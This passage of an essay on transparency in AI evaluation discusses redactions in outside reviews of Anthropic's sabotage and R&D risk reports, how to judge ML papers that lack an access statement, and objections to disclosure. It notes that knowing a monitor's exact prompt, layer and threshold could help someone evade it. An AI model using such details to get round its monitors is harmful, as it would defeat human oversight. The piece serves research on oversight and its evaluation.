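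Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the people who saw them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers can't inspect those examples, but they know that the examples count against the monitoring. Telling them this is much more useful than saying only that a conclusion draws on confidential data, because otherwise they would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

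Jurkovic and colleagues also disclose the limits of their access. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the researchers kept all their conclusions after receiving the company's comments. The veto is still worth disclosing because it means the public sees only the reviews that the company allows.

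METR had more access in the next assessment, but the public saw less of the important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said it did so to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

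Some of the redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more harmful, since other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) offers a more detailed model for handling redactions. Anthropic asked METR to judge them on four criteria:

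- What kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- Whether its stated reasons were good ones.
- Whether it struck a fair balance between its own interests and the public's.
- Whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be more confident that nothing was missing elsewhere. METR also sent Anthropic questions about assumptions on which the safety argument depended, and published the questions although it could not publish the answers. An experimenter could likewise publish their questions about a company's tuning when the company will answer them only in private.

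A report can sometimes describe a confidential number instead of disclosing it. METR thought readers needed to know something about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic difference in capability between two of its models. The final report stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, without publishing the figure. Readers still couldn't check it, but they knew what kind of evidence METR had seen.

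If no important evidence is missing, one sentence may be enough to say so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, says that, except where noted, none of them redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. The science of loss-of-control risk is immature, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. An evaluator therefore has to rely largely on judgment rather than just check that a company followed an accepted procedure, and outsiders can't examine that judgment if the evidence is secret.

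METR has at least disagreed with Anthropic in public. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These disagreements are evidence of METR's independence, but they don't answer Cotra's objection, because outsiders still can't check the reasoning.

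A comparison of two monitors is easier to open to outsiders than an assessment of a whole company. The invented company can't publish its customers' conversations, but it could publish its access statement and the monitors' verdicts, then let an outsider run both monitors on the private data. The outsider should report who chose the data, who could edit or veto the report, and which conclusions depend on evidence that the public can't see. For each of those conclusions, the outsider should say what readers could conclude from the public evidence alone.

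### Reading a paper that has no access statement

Most papers have no access statement, so readers have to reconstruct one. They can save time by starting with the questions most likely to settle whether the claim is sound.

1. Does the paper claim that a method is better, that a kind of access is valuable, or that people should deploy a particular package?
2. What did each technique have that the others lacked? The answer is often in the description of the training data or in an appendix of prompts.
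3. Which data decided the settings, the alarm threshold and when to stop training? The code is the best place to look.
4. Did the authors run the baselines themselves on the same test, and how many configurations did they try for each?
5. How much compute did each technique use?
6. Is the lead larger than the differences that luck could produce?

A reader checking the company's original 6-point claim could stop at the second question, because only the probe had labels.

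The third question includes alarm thresholds because they are easy to overlook. Raff and colleagues cite a study which found that, for three decades, malware researchers had leaked test information into their results by adjusting incorrectly for a target false-alarm rate.

If a missing fact could plausibly reverse a claim, the omission leaves the claim unsupported, but if the fact could change only the size of the advantage, the omission only weakens the claim. The same missing fact can matter more for one claim than for another.

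| Missing fact | Claim about a method or a kind of access | Claim about a package |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used in building | Sinks it | Sinks it for users who may have no labels |
| How the authors chose settings | Sinks it if the technique should work without labels | Sinks it for users who may have no labels |
| Number of configurations tried | Sinks a small lead, weakens a large one | Weakens it if users will have to retune |
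| Source of the baseline's score | Sinks it if the test data may differ | Sinks it if the test data may differ |
| Compute used | Sinks it if extra compute could explain the lead | Sinks it if the budget is tight |
| Number of training runs | Sinks a small lead, weakens a large one | Weakens it if users will have to retrain |
| Software versions | Usually weakens it | Usually weakens it |

Readers can judge whether a lead is small by comparing it with the lead that unequal tuning alone could produce. In the earlier example of two equally good techniques, trying 100 configurations of one and 5 of the other produced an average lead of 2.7 points. If a paper on a similar experiment leaves out its trial counts, a 1-point lead is therefore too small to show that one technique is better. A 20-point lead would still be evidence, though weaker, unless the baseline may have been run with default settings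 that work badly on the task, which could explain even a lead that large.

An omission is harmless if only the losing technique could have had the unreported advantage. A claim that fails these checks may later pass if the authors can supply the missing facts from their records.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Most of an access statement requires no new experiments, only records of what the researchers did, which limits the burden on small research groups. Some researchers don't keep such records, especially if they tune by hand. Gundersen and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers tuned about 45% of hyperparameters manually in papers at two leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. A group without records could still write "about 30 configurations, by hand", which is much more useful than reporting nothing.

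Rerunning baselines takes the most resources, but groups that lack them can still list copied scores outside the ranking. Small groups may benefit from access statements, because large groups can run far more tuning trials on their own methods. If a small group's method loses by 1 point after 5 trials, it may look promising to readers who can see that the winner had 500.

A more serious worry is that authors will fill in the statement without changing how they work, or fill it in wrongly. Many domain-adaptation papers named a selection rule that their code did not follow. Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers should help, because a reviewer can check an entry such as "100 configurations" against the experiment's logs. Reviewers could check one or two entries at random. I know of no trial that has tested this.

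Authors may also give poor answers because they don't understand why a question matters. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey of 900 people in which 84% were unsure or unaware that how an experiment is implemented can make its results vary. Each line of an access statement should therefore come with a short reason, such as "more trials raise the expected best score".

Some evidence suggests that reporting settings helps others reproduce results. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without using the original code, and succeeded more often when the papers specified their hyperparameters. This doesn't prove that making other authors report their settings would help, because careful authors may both report more and do more reliable work.

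The third objection is that disclosure could help attackers or competitors. An attacker who knows a monitor's exact prompt, layer and threshold may evade it more easily, but an access statement mostly lists kinds and amounts of information. Knowing that the company's probe used 2,000 labels and 100 configurations would do little to help someone hide misuse from it.

Compute is harder to disclose because AI developers often treat it as a trade secret. A company could report that one technique used three times as much as another without giving either amount. If that ratio is too sensitive, an outside evaluator could confirm that the difference is too small to explain the result. A company that won't do either can still use the technique it prefers, but it shouldn't expect others to accept its claim that the technique is better.
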